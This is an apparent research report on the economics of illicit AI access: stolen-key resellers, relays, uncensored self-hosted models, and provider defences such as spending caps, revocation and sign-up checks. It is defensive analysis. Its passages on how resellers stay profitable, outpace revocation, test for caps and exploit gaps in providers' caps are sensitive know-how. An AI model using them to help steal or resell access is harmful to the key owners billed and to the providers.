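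Of the 52 websites, 19 sold subscriptions, 18 sold credits and 15 were free. The study's main evidence on revenue concerns Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, according to its Discord page. If all of them had paid for the cheapest plan, at $19.99 a month, the service would have taken in about $280,000 a month. The researchers found only 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid at any time since September 2023. If all 183 were still subscribed to that plan, they would bring in less than $3,700 a month. Most customers have no reason to announce a purchase, so 183 is a minimum, and the true number of paying users could be almost anywhere between that and 14,000. Muah.AI's cheaper plans offered uncensored models, and its more expensive plans, which cost up to $99.99, added OpenAI's GPT-4 and other stronger models.

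### Can CloseRouter's price be honest?

If self-hosting costs a dollar or more per million tokens, some resale prices look impossible. According to Pogorelec, the reseller CloseRouter offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, while the official price was $1.12. At CloseRouter's price, a reseller renting eight H100s for $2.74 an hour each would have to process about 414 million tokens an hour to cover the rent.

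A server reads text much faster than it writes it, because it can take in many words of a request at once but has to produce an answer one token at a time. Even if a server could read ten times as fast as the one in the example and was busy day and night, the rent would come to 11 cents per million tokens, twice what CloseRouter charged.

Legitimate providers can also have very low prices. In AISI's tests, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, or just over a cent per million. Much of that text was probably material the model had already read earlier in the attack, for which providers charge very little. But the same test cost $46 on GLM-5.2, or 46 cents per million, so CloseRouter was far below the official price even for this kind of work. The seller could also be making its money on output, which is priced separately from input.

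CloseRouter advertised commercial models as well as open-weight ones, at around ten cents per million tokens, which makes an honest explanation less likely. Only the developer can self-host a closed model, and AISI paid about 85 cents per million tokens for Claude Opus. Ten cents is 12% of that, close to the 10% of market price that *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports for relays. Unless the offer covered only the smallest commercial models, CloseRouter was probably using stolen keys or farmed accounts, or substituting cheaper models, and it could have supplied GLM in the same way.

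The price alone can't show whether the seller hosts the model itself, since the seller might own old hardware, run a heavily compressed GLM or be losing money to attract customers. An investigator could buy access and fingerprint the model, as Zhang and colleagues did with other resellers. The investigator could also track outages, because if the GLM service failed whenever the commercial models did, the two would probably depend on the same accounts.

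### Which crimes need a better model

Open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models at hacking and judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

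The gap was wider on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was already behind the best when it was released. But open-weight models are improving quickly. Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model initial access, so a real company should be harder to attack.

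A delay of a few months makes no difference to many other crimes, because small models from years ago can already write a phishing email, keep up a romance scam or produce illegal sexual text. MythoMax-L2-13b, a small model from 2023, was the uncensored model that Lin and colleagues found behind the most websites (18 of the 52). For these crimes, the cost ceiling is close to the rent of a single GPU. The delay matters much more for finding new software flaws or running a long intrusion without human help, where a criminal who loses access to the best closed models has to accept more failures or wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

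Some criminals would pay extra to leave the commercial providers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the main drawback of using closed models for hacking was the risk that the provider's records would later reveal an attacker's methods and targets. A self-hosted model keeps no such records unless its operator wants them. This probably matters a lot to skilled intruders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were interested in GLM-5.2 soon after its release, and Pogorelec describes skilled forum members moving the same way. But a rented server still leaves a payment record and a disk that police can copy, so only people with their own hardware get the full benefit.

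### Moonshot's filtered training data

A developer that publishes a model's files can't take them back, so it has to act before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stages. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

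Moonshot then gave each version a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and three attempts to take control through each one. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. On the same test, the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

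In Moonshot's own test, the filter doubled the failure rate, but this would raise a criminal's cost per success by only about 12% if every task costs the same to attempt. The filter also removed only a sixth of the model's gain since Kimi K3, so most of the model's hacking ability seems to come from its programming skill, which Moonshot does not want to remove. Criminals who want the ability the filter removed can use DeepSeek's model.

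The experiment is still useful because developers rarely publish a comparison with and without such a filter. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid giving everyone abilities beyond those of closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every developer of open-weight models followed that rule, it would preserve some of the delay that the ceiling for advanced hacking depends on, but one developer following it does little while a competitor publishes a better model.

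### Controls by model-hosting sites

Hugging Face reviews uncensored models mainly when users report them, and only about 17% of the uncensored models in the study carried the site's warning label. Lin and colleagues recommend that hosting sites look for such models themselves, which their software shows is technically possible. The software also records which models descend from which, so a site could remove an uncensored model together with its compressed copies.

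Running the software across the whole site would flag many ordinary models, despite its 99% accuracy. Suppose 2% of 700,000 models are uncensored and the software gets 1% of each kind wrong. It would flag 13,860 uncensored models and 6,860 ordinary ones, so about a third of the flags would be wrong and a human would have to check them all. Many of the uncensored models also have lawful users, including novelists and security staff. Removing every model the study counted would also remove Mistral-7B.

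Removal would do little to anyone who already has a copy. A third of the uncensored models in the study were also on at least one of five other hosting sites, mostly the Chinese platforms OpenCSG and ModelScope. OpenCSG was among the sites that promised to act on the findings. If the large sites cooperated, a beginner would have to search longer and run a greater risk of downloading an infected file, while an experienced operator would barely be affected. Removal could work better against uncensored versions of the newest and largest models, because offering a 1.4-terabyte download for free is expensive and fewer people will keep a public copy online.

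### Controls by companies that rent out servers

A company that rents out servers usually can't see what its customers ask a model, but it knows how much hardware they rent and how they pay. This information is most useful against operators of very large models, who need two dozen powerful chips at once and spend tens of thousands of dollars a month. The company can afford to check the identity of a customer who spends that much, but it can't spend much time on somebody renting a single card for a dollar an hour, which is enough to run a small uncensored model. Companies that host open-weight models themselves and charge by the token are better placed to stop misuse, because requests pass through their machines and they can close an account.

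Lin and colleagues also want rental companies to check the data that customers use to train models. This would be intrusive for every business with private data, and it would not affect the thousands of uncensored models that already exist.

Closing a server doesn't keep a prepared operator offline for long. Copying 1.4 terabytes to a new machine takes about three hours over a fast connection, and copying a small model takes minutes. The operator may lose prepaid rent and has to find another company that will accept the payment. If that company charges 50% more, the cost per million tokens on eight H100s that are busy half the time rises from $2.19 to $3.29. If the operator instead kept the same server but lost half its usage, the cost would rise to $4.38. The rent for a self-hosted service doesn't fall when customers leave, so an intervention that drives them away can hurt the service more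 than one that raises the price of its hardware.

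## Putting the accounts together and finding the cost that matters

A reseller of stolen access, a relay that runs on free credits and an operator with a rented server can charge similar prices but have very different weak points. A monthly account for each one shows which cost increases could put it out of business and which would have little effect.

### A stolen-key reseller's month

This account extends the earlier example of an invented service with 200 customers. Only its $60 price, which Sugue reports, comes from a real service. Each customer now uses $1,000 worth of AI a month at list price, up from $200, because unlimited plans attract heavy users such as programmers who run coding agents.

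| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price (p) | $60 | Reported price of a real service |
| Share lost in payment (f) | 10% | Assumed |
| Customers (N) | 200 | Assumed |
| Monthly use per customer (u) | 1,000 official dollars | Assumed |
| Price of a working key (a) | $30 | Assumed, as no reliable market price exists |
| Daily use of each key (b) | 500 official dollars | Assumed, between the $28 and $3,900 seen at the relay Sysdig studied |
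| Key lifetime (d) | 20 days | Assumed, close to the three weeks that METR's key lasted |
| Fixed costs (F) | $2,000 | Assumed |

Each key provides 10,000 official dollars of use, so the access cost k is 0.3 cents per official dollar. Together, the customers use 200,000 official dollars, which takes 20 keys. The operator collects $12,000, loses $1,200 of it in taking payment, spends $600 on keys and $2,000 on fixed costs, and keeps $8,200. The owners of the keys receive bills for $200,000.

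The operator could pay much more for access before losing money. Each customer brings in $54 after payment losses and uses 1,000 official dollars, so before fixed costs, the operator breaks even when access costs 5.4 cents per official dollar. At that cost, a $30 key has to yield about 556 official dollars before someone revokes it. Fixed costs of $10 per customer lower the break-even access cost to 4.4 cents and raise the required yield to 682 official dollars, and the keys in this account yield nearly fifteen times that amount.

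Average use is the least certain of these inputs, and the result depends heavily on it. If customers averaged only $200 of use a month, a key would need to yield only $136 to cover all the costs. The key yield is also uncertain. If each $30 key yielded only $607, the average that Sysdig observed, this service would lose about $1,100 a month.

### Changing one input at a time

Spending on keys in this account equals $12,000 divided by the key lifetime in days, so it rises slowly at first and then very quickly as lifetimes shorten:

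| Key lifetime | Keys needed a month | Spending on keys | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 | $600 | $8,200 |
| 10 days | 40 | $1,200 | $7,600 |
| 5 days | 80 | $2,400 | $6,400 |
| 2 days | 200 | $6,000 | $2,800 |
| 1 day | 400 | $12,000 | −$3,200 |

Cutting the lifetime from 20 days to 10 might take a provider a lot of work but costs the operator only $600. Cutting it from two days to one costs the operator $6,000 and puts the service out of business, because the break-even lifetime is about 33 hours.

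The next table returns to the original account and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Monthly profit | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Key lifetime halves to 10 days | $7,600 | 7% |
| Key price doubles to $60 | $7,600 | 7% |
| Payment losses double to 20% | $7,000 | 15% |
| Fixed costs double to $4,000 | $6,200 | 24% |
| Half the customers leave | $3,100 | 62% |
| Every key has a $500 spending cap | −$3,200 | More than 100% |

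The order would differ for a service that already struggles to find keys. If keys last two days, halving their lifetime costs the operator five times as much as doubling payment losses does. An analyst needs at least a rough estimate of key yield before recommending an intervention, because the same one can have almost no effect on one reseller and put another out of business.

### Why a low cap is different from faster revocation

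A spending cap and a shorter lifetime both reduce what a key yields, but an operator can respond to faster revocation by using each key more heavily. Some thefts in Muncaster's report exceeded $100,000 a day, and at that rate a key would yield the necessary $682 in about ten minutes. This service's customers use only about $6,700 a day, but a single key that served all of them would reach $682 in two and a half hours, and few key owners check their usage that often.

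A cap limits the total a thief can take from each key, however fast they work. A cap of $5,000 per key at most halves the original yield. At $500, the operator needs 400 keys a month and loses money. At $100, the operator needs 2,000 keys, which would cost $60,000, five times the service's revenue.

Finding that many keys would also be difficult. Okta found about one working AI key for every 245 infected computers. At that rate, finding the original 20 keys would require data from about 4,900 computers, and finding 400 would require data from nearly 98,000. If all operators needed twenty times as many keys, they would bid up the price, so the $30 in the account would probably rise too.

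A $100 cap would make the service lose money only if it covered at least about 94% of keys. If half the keys in the pool have the cap and the rest still yield $10,000, the average yield is $5,050 and the operator's profit falls only to about $7,600. An operator who can test for caps before buying would do better by paying more for uncapped keys and ignoring the others.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set spending caps, according to Okta, but Unit 42 says many providers have no limit by default because they don't want to interrupt work whose token use is hard to predict. Unit 42 also warns that a thief with a privileged developer account can remove billing limits, so a cap raises the cost of access only if the stolen account lacks permission to change it.

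### Free-credit relays and rented servers

A relay that depends on free credits can't afford to offer this reseller's plan. If an account with a $100 credit costs $7, k is 7 cents, and a customer who brings in $54 after payment losses costs $70 to serve. The relay has to charge by use instead. If it charges 10% of the official price, it keeps 9 cents per official dollar after payment losses, of which 2 cents remain after it pays for accounts. On sales of 200,000 official dollars a month, that comes to $4,000, or $2,000 after the same fixed costs.

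If the provider closes just one account in eight before anyone uses the credit, k rises to 8 cents and the relay only breaks even. But the stolen-key reseller could lose half its keys before using them and still make $7,600.

A self-hosted service with 400 customers paying $60 each receives $21,600 after payment losses. It pays $15,800 to rent eight H100s and $2,000 in other fixed costs, which leaves $3,800. It would make a small loss if the rent rose by 25% or if 71 customers left. The stolen-key reseller could lose 160 of its 200 customers and still cover its costs, because it spends less on keys as use falls.

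### What a real illegal business spent

The stolen-key reseller keeps 68% of its revenue, which is suspiciously high. Few illegal businesses have public accounts to compare it with, but in the early 2010s rival online pharmacies hacked each other and leaked the records. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses the leaked records of GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, three programmes that sold unauthorised and counterfeit medicines. These records cover more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had earlier placed test orders with all three programmes and found every order in the right database, which is good evidence that the leaks were genuine.

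The programmes handled the products, websites and payments, and paid independent advertisers, called affiliates, a commission on each sale. RX-Promotion's balance sheet for March to September 2010 is the most detailed:

| Share of revenue | RX-Promotion | Invented stolen-key reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Finding customers | 38.1% (commissions) | 6.7% (promotion) |
| The product | 17.6% (medicine and shipping) | 5.0% (keys) |
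| Taking payment | 13.2% | 10.0% |
| Servers and hosting | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Everything else | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Profit | 16.3% | 68.3% |

RX-Promotion's margin was not unusually low. In chat logs, the operators of GlavMed and SpamIt put their own profit at 10% to 20% of revenue. The invented reseller's accounts probably leave out part of the cost of attracting customers, and Lenhard found that some relays run affiliate programmes. If this reseller paid affiliates 38.1% of sales instead of spending $800 on promotion, its profit would fall to about $4,400, or 37% of revenue. Each key would then have to yield about $1,200 to cover the service's costs, up from $682, so a higher, less disruptive cap would be enough to make the reseller lose money.

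Payment problems did more damage than the processing fee suggests. When RX-Promotion lost its payment processing for controlled drugs, it simultaneously lost sales, paid large fines and had to give affiliates higher average commissions. It made a loss in at least one month. Processors also commonly held back 10% of the money for up to 180 days to cover disputed payments, and the operators of GlavMed and SpamIt assumed they might never receive it. A sensitivity table that changes one input at a time doesn't show how one failure can raise several costs together.

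Hosting, by contrast, was so cheap that doubling its price would have cost RX-Promotion less than 1% of revenue. The best affiliates were much harder to replace. The top 10% brought in 75% to 90% of revenue, and McCoy and colleagues estimated that undermining the top three to ten affiliates would affect 25% to 40% of it. For the invented reseller, losing 30% of its customers would cost about $3,100 a month, five times as much as halving the key lifetime. But affiliates could easily move to another programme, so the market as a whole would lose fewer sales than the programme they left.

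These records come from a trade that took card payments and mailed physical goods. An AI reseller paid in cryptocurrency doesn't depend on a card processor, and it may find customers through a forum for free. Still, the pharmacies' margin shows that an illegal service can have cheap supplies without being very profitable.

### What operators do when costs rise

An operator whose costs rise can charge more, supply something worse, accept a lower profit or close. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that appears in the price. Suppose faster revocation cuts the key lifetime to two days. The cost of serving a customer rises from $3 to $30, and the original reseller's profit falls from $8,200 to $2,800. If the operator then raises the price from $60 to $69, customers pay $9 of the $27 cost increase, so the pass-through is one-third. To recover the whole $27, the operator would have to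 raise the price by $30, because a tenth of any price increase is lost to payment losses.

Whether a price rise helps depends on elasticity, the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price. The rise from $60 to $69 is 15%. If 30% of customers leave, the elasticity is −2. The operator then has 140 customers and makes about $2,500, less than if the price had stayed the same. If only 7.5% leave, the elasticity is −0.5, and the operator makes about $3,900 from the remaining 185. Hobbyists are probably much more sensitive to price than hackers planning a break-in.

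An operator that loses keys while its rivals keep theirs can't raise its price much without losing customers to them. If keys become scarce for all resellers at once, they can all charge more.

Legal prices limit how much resellers can charge, since customers have little reason to pay a thief more than the provider charges. Legitimate plans comparable to the real $60 service start at about $100. At that price, with the same 200 customers, this reseller could pay 8 cents per official dollar and would need only $375 from each key. A cap below $375 would therefore make the service unprofitable even at the legal price. Buyers who live where the providers don't sell, or who want to hide from investigators, might pay more, until an open-weight model became cheaper.

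The operator may do better by supplying a worse product than by raising the price. With keys that last two days, access costs 3 cents per official dollar. If nobody notices, secretly sending half of all requests to a model that costs 1 cent instead saves $10 per customer and raises the profit from $2,800 to $4,800. The operator could also slow the service down or quietly limit how much each customer can use.

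Some operators will quit before their profit reaches zero, because the account includes no wage for their own work. Someone who could earn $2,000 a month elsewhere would stop running this service once keys yielded less than about $880 each. Others would switch to free credits or open-weight models and keep their customers.

### Enforcement as a tax on sellers

The fixed costs include expected losses from seizures but not a price for the fear of prison. Research on illegal drugs offers a way to estimate one. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986) treats enforcement as a cost that drug dealers pass on to their customers, much like a tax. If police always seize a third of a drug, dealers have to ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users buy, and the price has to cover the extra half kilogram.

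Dealers also want payment for the risks they take. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) breaks down the retail price of cocaine in 1990. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24% of the price, compensation for the risk of violence 33%, and the wholesale price in Colombia 1%. Similarly, an AI reseller who faces a 1% chance of arrest each month, and would want $200,000 to accept the likely sentence, needs $2,000 a month to make the risk worthwhile. That would double the fixed costs in the account, though a reseller in a country that never prosecutes such cases could ignore it.

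Reuter and Kleiman also explained why pressure high in the supply chain may raise the retail price only a little. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of heroin that costs $50,000 a kilogram at the US border and $500,000 on the street. If the border price rises by $25,000 and each dealer passes on only that increase, the street price rises by about 5%. If every dealer's costs grow in proportion to the drug's value, for example because theft by employees costs more, the street price rises by 50%. They consider the question open and suspect that the true figure lies between the two.

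The same uncertainty applies to relays. Suppose account merchants raise the cost of access from 7 cents to 9 cents per official dollar, and a reseller at the end of the chain currently charges 15 cents. The retail price would rise to 17 cents if the reseller passed on only the extra 2 cents, and to more than 19 cents if it rose in proportion. The new price would probably be closer to 17 cents, because payment losses are the main cost here that grows with the price.

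Evidence on how extra enforcement affects drug prices is discouraging. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price of cocaine was only a quarter as high. They still think enforcement raises prices in the long run, but argue that a modest amount achieves most of the effect and that preventing a mass market is easier than shrinking one. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, found that prohibition itself raises prices far above the likely legal level, but found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise them further. They warn that the studies are few and have serious problems. Aziani (2026), reviewing Reuter's work, also concludes that lighter enforcement can provide many of the intended benefits of prohibition.

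This is a reason to doubt that more arrests alone would make stolen AI access expensive. It applies less to spending caps, which limit how much a thief can steal without relying on fear of punishment. AI companies can also change the product that criminals are stealing, an option drug police don't have.

### Choosing a chokepoint

An input can have a large effect on one operator's accounts and still be a poor target for intervention. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reviewed a decade of research on criminal suppliers and proposed judging interventions partly by the price of an input, how easily criminals can replace it after a takedown, and how much value they get from it before it stops working. For AI services, an analyst should also ask how many operators share the input and how much blocking it would burden defenders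 and legitimate users.

Two efforts against fake accounts show why it matters how easily merchants can replace them. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them. It didn't change its registration process, and merchants were selling new accounts within two weeks. Google restricted the cheap phone numbers that merchants used to verify accounts. This raised the price of accounts by 30% to 40%, but merchants kept selling them.

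Thomas and colleagues present Google's result as a partial success, but an increase of that size would make the relay that pays $7 for a $100 credit unprofitable. A 30% rise would bring the cost of an account to $9.10, slightly more than the $9 the relay keeps from selling the credit. The relay would have to raise its price or find another source of access.

Takedowns of criminal infrastructure had mixed results. McColo hosted the control systems of several large spam networks. Disconnecting it in 2008 cut spam by more than 35%, and the spammers took five months to move to other hosts. The MegaD spam network recovered from a separate takedown within a month. Payment accounts were harder to replace, partly because few banks would serve merchants who advertised through spam.

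Applied to inputs that AI resellers use, these tests give very different answers:

| Input | Who shares it | How operators replace it | Who else bears the cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular stolen key | One pool of customers | They buy another, for $30 in this account | The owner, who has to install a new key |
| Relay software | Many relays | They copy it again for free | Companies that use it lawfully |
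| Accounts opened in bulk | Many relays, and fraudsters outside AI | They buy new ones, at a higher price if sign-up checks improve | Real customers, who face more checks |
| Keys without a low spending cap | Most services that rely on stolen keys | They look for owners or providers that still allow them | Customers whose use grows quickly |

Relay software is the clearest example of a widely shared input that is still a poor chokepoint. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* says that 11 of the 17 resellers Zhang and colleagues identified used one-api or its offshoot new-api. Since anyone can keep a copy, removing the programs from a website would barely affect an existing relay.

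Keys without a low cap look like a much better target, but the cost to legitimate customers could be large. Suppose a provider sets a default cap of $500 on 100,000 new keys, and thieves would otherwise take $10,000 of use from each of 20 of them. The cap would prevent $190,000 of theft at list price. If 3% of the owners hit the cap while doing legitimate work, and each interruption costs $20 in staff time, the interruptions cost $60,000 in total and the cap is worthwhile. If each interruption costs more than about $63, the cap does more harm than the theft it prevents, not counting any crimes committed with the stolen access. A business whose customer service stops working overnight could easily lose more than that.

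## Cutting off stolen and fraudulent access

A provider can raise a relay's access cost, k = a / (b × d), in three ways. It can make working keys or accounts more expensive (a), limit how much customers can use each one per day (b), or end that use sooner (d). Most of these measures also require developers, code-hosting sites and key owners to act, and many of the failures below happen because they don't.

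### Keeping keys out of public view

Preventing leaks raises a, because resellers have fewer keys to buy. Developers have to do most of this work, but leaks are increasing. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found about 28.65 million keys, passwords and other secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%.

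The growth rate depends on which count for 2024 is right. The new report puts it at about 21 million, but *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23.8 million, which would make the growth about 20%. The paper also warns against treating security companies' counts as incident reports. A detected secret may not work, or no one may ever steal it.

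Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked any upload to public code that contains a credential it recognises, unless the developer overrides the block. For its report *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security searched a snapshot of 224 million public code projects and tried each credential on the service that had issued it. In July 2026, 543,699 still worked. The block roughly halves the rate at which recognised credentials reach public code, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of kinds that GitHub doesn't block by default. These include keys for Google's Gemini models, which aren't blocked because they look the same as Google Maps keys, which developers are supposed to put in web pages.

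Google has made some leaked keys useless to AI resellers without having to find them. Since 19 June 2026, it has refused Gemini requests from any key whose owner has not restricted it to particular services. Before that, an unrestricted key that a developer had published for maps could also be used for Gemini if the same project had Gemini enabled. Leaked keys restricted to Gemini still work.

Scanning source code also misses keys that appear only when a developer's tools assemble the finished website. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), researchers searched finished pages instead and emailed the owners of sites with working keys. Of the 53 who acknowledged the problem, 39 had not known about it. One common cause was a build tool that copied private settings into the code sent to visitors' browsers.

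### Minutes to first abuse, years to revocation

Scanning and revocation shorten d. A scanner can find a leaked key, but only the key's owner or the provider can revoke it. GitHub forwards leaked keys to the companies that issued them, but according to Truffle Security, GitHub's programme doesn't require those companies to revoke them.

Thieves act much faster. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro published working Amazon keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Intruders looked up the account's spending and available models, then tried hundreds of times to run a model, but Entro had set the keys to block this. Entro used only a few accounts and put the keys where thieves were likely to look, so a key on an obscure website might go untried for longer.

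GitGuardian measured the other end of the process. For GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022:

| Interval | Measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From leak to first attempted use | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest | Cabra |
| Time a key stays on a public web page | 12 months on average | *Keys on Doormats* |
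| From warning the owner to revocation | 26% of working keys within 14 days, 44% within 172 days | *Keys on Doormats* |
| From 2022 to January 2025 | Nearly 70% still worked | GitGuardian |
| From 2022 to January 2026 | More than 64% still worked | GitGuardian |

An owner has to revoke a leaked key, because removing it from the page does not stop a thief who has already copied it. Within two weeks of the warnings in *Keys on Doormats*, the number of OpenAI keys on the affected pages fell by 71%, but many owners removed a key without revoking it. GitGuardian thinks companies leave old secrets active because replacing one could break a working product.

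None of these studies followed the same keys from leak to abuse to revocation, so they can't give d directly. Truffle Security's median age of 784 days shouldn't be read as the typical lifetime of a leaked key. The snapshot closed almost a year before the company tested the keys, and the sample includes only keys that still worked, so it leaves out every key that an owner revoked quickly.

Fast automatic revocation could still hurt a reseller. At $500 of use a day, a provider that revoked a key within an hour would leave the invented service with $21 of use for its $30. A faster thief would take far more in that hour, so revocation works better with a limit on how quickly use can grow. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a "ramp limit", which lets a customer's use of a model rise each minute by only a set amount above its recent peak. This limit also inconveniences honest customers whose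 traffic jumps suddenly.

A provider that worries about breaking a customer's product could immediately lower the spending limit on a reported key, then revoke the key after warning the customer. Neither step helps with keys that thieves copy from infected computers or private servers, because public scanners don't detect them. The provider or the owner has to notice the unusual use.

### Which spending caps actually stop use

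A hard cap limits b × d, the total use a thief can get from a key. Providers can impose a cap by default, or customers can set their own. Five sets of instructions describe limits that stop requests: OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Billing* for its Gemini service, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*.

Amazon and Microsoft still leave most customers to build their own spending cutoffs. In August, Amazon's cloud business extended its automatic warnings about unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock, its AI service (AWS, 2026). These warnings don't block further spending, and budget alerts usually arrive within 24 hours of the overspend, according to Amazon documentation quoted in *AWS Budgets Has a 24-Hour Delay. Your Bedrock Bill Doesn't* (Celikkanat, 2026). *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*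 explains how a customer can connect an alert to a program that blocks further requests. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two versions of a similar system, and the cheaper one takes about an hour to react. Microsoft (2026) published a comparable design for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud.

| Provider | What stops use | Default cap | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
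| OpenAI | A hard limit on an organisation or project | A monthly limit that depends on the customer's tier | The customer must turn on enforcement of any lower limit |
| Anthropic | A monthly cap, plus any lower limit the customer sets | $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on tier | Customers with custom contracts have no monthly cap |
| Google (Gemini) | Tier and project caps, or an empty prepaid balance | $250, $2,000 or at least $20,000 | Project caps can take about 10 minutes to work |
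| Google Cloud | A cap on one service in one project | None | The customer pays for use before the cap takes effect |
| Mistral | A monthly limit on each workspace | None for a workspace | The customer must set it |
| AWS | A limit that pauses a whole project | None | Only a limited number of customers can use it so far |
| Microsoft (Azure) | A cut-off that the customer builds | None | Speed depends on the billing data behind it |

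The gap at Amazon matters because a single Amazon key accounted for about four-fifths of the use in the pool Sysdig observed. Amazon's new limit would close the gap for customers who turn it on, but many businesses may not want to. The limit stops everything in the project, including parts unrelated to AI, and Amazon deletes the project's data if nobody responds within 90 days.

Some default spending caps are already low enough to affect the invented reseller, who needs $682 of use from a $30 key to break even. A thief can take at most $500 a month from an Anthropic customer on the $500 tier. The seller of the key could respond by lowering the price. At a break-even access cost of 4.4 cents per official dollar, the reseller could still pay up to $22 for a key that yields $500, so the cap would put the reseller out of business only if nobody could steal and test keys that cheaply. The cap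 also resets each month, so the thief can take another $500 if the owner still hasn't noticed.

Automatic upgrades weaken these defaults for established customers. Google moves a customer to its highest tier after $1,000 in total payments and 30 days. The Mexican developers whose stolen Gemini key produced an $82,000 bill normally spent $180 a month. Under the current rules, a customer spending that much would reach the highest tier within six months and have a cap of at least $20,000, more than a hundred times its normal monthly spending. A default cap based on recent use would suit such a customer better, provided it was easy to raise.

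A ten-minute delay matters mainly when a thief uses the service very quickly. At the $500 a day in the invented reseller's accounts, a thief would get only about $3.50 of use in that time. Google's prepaid plan avoids most of the risk by stopping every key on the account when the balance reaches zero, but a customer who turns on automatic top-ups without a monthly limit loses that protection.

Providers can also remove spending caps. Users in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* complained that OpenAI had removed limits that used to stop their projects. Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought hard caps back on 22 July. Four days later, Willison wrote that he wanted his own AI applications to stop as soon as their spending reached a set amount. An interruption costs a developer like him less than an unlimited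 bill.

Some customers report that spending caps lock them out too early or fail to stop usage. One Google user, in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), described being locked out after spending less than half the permitted amount. Another, in *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, said that a cap had failed to stop a malfunctioning task for four days. Two complaints can't show how often caps fail, but a provider should test for both kinds of error before relying on caps.

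### Limiting where and how long a key works

A customer can tell a provider to accept a key only from the network addresses of the customer's own servers. The key is useless to a relay elsewhere, so the price of a usable key (a) rises. Kirk recommends this restriction along with spending caps. It suits a company whose software runs on a few fixed machines better than one whose staff work from home or whose servers often change address. It also does little against an intruder who already controls one of the permitted servers.

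Short-lived credentials reduce d even if nobody detects the theft. The customer's software regularly requests a new credential, and the old one expires after, say, an hour. At $500 of use a day, a stolen credential with an hour left provides about $21 of use. If it cost the operator $30, k would be $1.44, more than the official price. But a thief who controls the machine that requests credentials can keep getting new ones, so the customer still has to find the intrusion.

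Stolen credentials lose value when they expire. Most of the Anthropic session tokens in Okta's infostealer batch had already expired. Most companies have been slower to make their software's keys expire. GitGuardian's announcement, published by CIO Influence (2026), attributes about 60% of violations of companies' security policies to long-lived credentials. Switching to short-lived keys takes engineering work, and small developers may find a permanent key much easier to use.

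### Making fake accounts more expensive

Sign-up checks raise the price of an account (a). Thomas and colleagues measured how that price changes in two studies before their review of interventions against criminal suppliers.

*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013) tracked 27 merchants of fake Twitter accounts for ten months and used accounts bought from them to learn how to recognise the rest. During active months, these merchants appeared to be responsible for 10% to 20% of all new accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. They earned between $127,000 and $459,000. Twitter then used the study's method to identify several million accounts and disabled about 95% of them. The merchants kept delivering at nearly the same prices, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards no longer worked. For a buyer who received no replacements, the price of a working account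 had therefore risen tenfold. Advertised prices did not reflect this increase, which faded as merchants registered new accounts.

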